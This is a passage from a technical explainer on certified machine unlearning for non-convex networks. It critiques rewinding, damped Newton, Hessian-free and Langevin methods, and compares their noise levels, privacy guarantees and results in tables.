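Repeating three quarters of the training lowers the noise by less than a fifth, because rewinding removes only the deleted data's most recent contributions to the weights, which the bound amplifies least. The earlier contributions remain, and the bound multiplies each by 1 + ηL at every later step. When 74% of the training is repeated, the bound on the gap is 85, compared with about 0.11 for a convex loss with the same constants.

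Mu and Klabjan do not prove the constants either. They take G from the largest batch gradient seen during training, although the theorem needs a limit on the gradient of every single record. They estimate L by perturbing the trained weights 100 times and dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the weights (the appendix prints this ratio upside down). Sampling can miss the steepest places, and curvature near the final model is a poor guide to curvature early in training. They also had to replace the network's ReLU activations to make the loss smooth.

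A developer who did not save a checkpoint can reconstruct the earlier parameters by solving the gradient step backwards, which is a well-behaved problem when η is below 1/L. In tests, this worked well for up to half of the training run, after which errors built up.

### Results at a fixed noise level

In their main comparisons, Mu and Klabjan set the noise to 0.01 for every method instead of deriving it from a target ε. For the hospital network at 74%, a gap of 85 with this noise gives a μ of about 8,500 and an ε of about 36 million. The experiments therefore measure how the methods behave, but their certificates provide no meaningful guarantee.

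The larger network is a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters that classifies photographs of celebrities by gender. The researchers deleted all photographs of some of the 100 celebrities, which made up about 2% of the data. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC on test data | AUC on deleted data, before | AUC on deleted data, after |
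|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.946 |
| Rewinding by 74% | 0.953 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| Damped Newton step | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Hessian-free unlearning | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.956 |
| Fine-tuning, no certificate | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Of these methods, only retraining and rewinding clearly change the model's behavior on the deleted people's data. Rewinding changes it too much, partly because the noise harms predictions on all the data. The damped Newton step and ordinary fine-tuning leave the model almost unchanged.

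Mu and Klabjan also attacked the models to find out whether a record had been in the training data. An attack comparing outputs before and after deletion reached an AUC of 0.72 against the model rewound by 74% and 0.81 against the retrained model. The retrained model contains no trace of the deleted photographs, so the attack's success must partly reflect differences between the groups of people. Mu and Klabjan call such attacks an imperfect metric.

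### Rewinding with random batches

Large networks train on random batches, which the original theorem does not cover. In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan extend it by imagining that the actual run and the retraining run draw the same batches wherever possible. When a batch contains a deleted record, the retraining run gets a retained record in its place. This bounds the expected distance between the two final models, for parameters confined to a bounded region, by

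(2gG/(nL)) · [(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K]

A bound on the average distance is not enough for a certificate, because individual runs may end up farther apart. By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The noise therefore has to grow by a factor of 1/δ, which is 100,000 at the usual δ, on top of the exponential growth.

This explains why Mu and Klabjan used ε = 10,000,000 and δ = 0.2 when they compared their method with that of Koloskova and colleagues on the hospital data. Even then, rewinding by 35% lowered the test AUC from 0.740 to 0.723, while noisy fine-tuning kept it at 0.739. An ε of ten million gives no practical guarantee, so the result does not show which method is more accurate under a meaningful one.

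They also ran tests without noise. On the hospital data, rewinding moved the model away from the original and towards the retrained one. Continuing from the final model, as *Descent-to-Delete* does, moved it away from both. On the photographs, continuing hardly moved the model, which seemed stuck at a stationary point. Rewinding did move it, but barely changed its distance from the retrained model.

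### Newton steps with added curvature

The damped Newton step comes from Zhang, Dong and colleagues, whose error bound for non-convex losses came up earlier. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) writes the update as

θ⁻ = θ* − (H + λI)⁻¹∇f_R(θ*)

where f_R is the loss on the retain set and H its Hessian at the trained model θ*. The paper describes the added λ as making the problem locally convex.

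In a direction where the curvature is −1 and the gradient is 0.1, an ordinary Newton step divides the gradient by −1 and moves uphill by 0.1. Adding λ = 2 to the curvature makes the step go downhill by 0.1 instead. With λ = 2,000, the value in Mu and Klabjan's test on the ResNet-18, the step goes downhill by only 0.00005. Steps this small are why the AUC on the deleted photographs hardly changed.

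The guarantee then depends almost entirely on the limit on the size of the weights. In that test the weights had a norm of at most 21, so any two models were at most 42 apart, and with λ this large the error bound cannot be much smaller than 42. Hiding a distance of 42 at ε = 1 takes noise of about 157 per weight, but the researchers added 0.01. As with Koloskova and colleagues' radius C₀, noise on that scale would hide every difference between two models of that size, including the useful ones.

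Later work has mainly reduced the computation these steps require. Hessian-free unlearning, by Qiao and colleagues, computes a correction vector for each record during training, so a deletion only requires adding vectors. For 32,000 photographs and 11.2 million parameters, this requires storing about 360 billion numbers, or 1.4 terabytes. Mu and Klabjan therefore computed vectors only for the records they planned to delete, which a real developer could not know in advance. They report that training for their own method was up to 88 times faster. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also lists versions for graph-structured data and for removing a single feature from all records.

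*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) addresses deletions that move the minimum too far for a single Newton step to work. It proves fast convergence from any distance and adds noise scaled in each direction according to the Hessian. But its bound on the distance between the old and new minima relies on a uniformly convex regulariser, such as the ridge penalty. A penalty can provide this bound only if its curvature outweighs any negative curvature from the data. In the two-weight network, any penalty weak enough to let the network learn is too weak to do this.

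### Waiting for noise to mix the runs

Langevin unlearning, by Chien and colleagues, has a version for non-convex losses. It relies on runs of noisy gradient descent on the same data approaching the same distribution, wherever they start. For this to happen at a known rate, the limiting distribution has to satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, which rules out severe bottlenecks between regions of the parameter space.

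The two-weight network with weight decay of 0.1 has such a bottleneck. The loss is 0.095 at its two minima and 0.5 at the origin between them, so it has to rise by 0.405 for a run to cross. Suppose each step adds noise with variance 0.04η, which makes the weights vary by about 0.1 in the steep direction around a minimum. The crossing time is then proportional to e^(0.405/0.02), or about 600 million. Larger noise would shorten it but spread the weights further around each minimum.

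Koloskova and colleagues add that the developer needs the loss's smoothness constant just to choose the noise level, and that this constant is rarely available for a modern network. Chourasia and Shah's earlier analysis of noisy training also requires the constant, and it assumes that the loss is bounded. Chien and colleagues considered their own non-convex bound too loose for practical use, and Mu and Klabjan quote that remark to explain why they left the method out of their experiments.

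### Larger networks

The noise is harder to tolerate in larger networks because its norm grows with the number of weights. A σ of 0.25 produces noise of norm 35 in a network with 20,000 weights and 835 in a ResNet-18. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that noisy fine-tuning greatly reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. It proposes confining the noise to one subspace of the weights at a time. If the developer splits 20,000 weights into ten equal groups, noise with a σ of 0.25 has a norm of 11 at each step instead of 35, and training can recover some of the lost accuracy before the next group receives noise.

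Every group still needs noise eventually, because a direction without noise could reveal the deleted data. If the proof must also cover every starting model within a ball, then by the earlier argument the finished model cannot reliably benefit from the original one, regardless of the order in which the noise is added.

None of these experiments includes a language model. With noisy fine-tuning at ε = 1, the norm of the noise is at least 2√d/μ times that of everything the noisy steps preserve or learn, where d is the number of weights. This ratio is about 1,100 for the small CIFAR-10 network, 25,000 for a ResNet-18 and 240,000 for a language model with a billion parameters. Later fine-tuning would have to rebuild the model from noise. That takes a few dozen epochs for a small image classifier, but for a language model it would mean repeating most of the pre-training, which unlearning is meant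 to avoid. Zhang and colleagues also treat large deep models as a future application, possible once certified unlearning overcomes non-convexity.

The table compares the methods for which there are enough details. "Largest network" counts only networks that the method changed as a whole.

| Method | What replaces contraction | Noise | Largest network | Compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
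| Gradient clipping | Limit on the starting model's norm, strong weight decay | At ε = 1, at least 7.5 times the length of what the steps preserve, in every direction | 20,000 parameters | 23 epochs instead of 30 for 50% accuracy, probably without help from the old model |
| Model clipping | Limit on the model's norm at every step | 2C₂ per weight for six steps at ε = 1 | 20,000 parameters | 24 epochs instead of 30 for 50% accuracy, with the same doubt |
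| Rewind-to-Delete | Smooth loss, bounded gradients, saved checkpoint | Grows exponentially with L and the number of steps | 11.2 million parameters, noise fixed at 0.01 | Always fewer steps, but lower test AUC on the photographs and no meaningful ε |
| Rewinding with random batches | The same, with bounded parameters | The same growth, multiplied by 1/δ | 11.2 million parameters | Fewer steps, but lower test AUC on the hospital data even at ε = 10 million |
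| Damped Newton step | Bounded weights, slowly changing Hessian, added curvature | About 157 per weight in the ResNet-18 test, for ε = 1 | 11.2 million parameters, noise fixed at 0.01 | Equal test AUC, but the model hardly changes and ε is not meaningful |
| Langevin unlearning | Smooth loss, noisy training, isoperimetric inequality | Bound depends exponentially on several settings | Tested only on convex losses | Unknown for deep networks |
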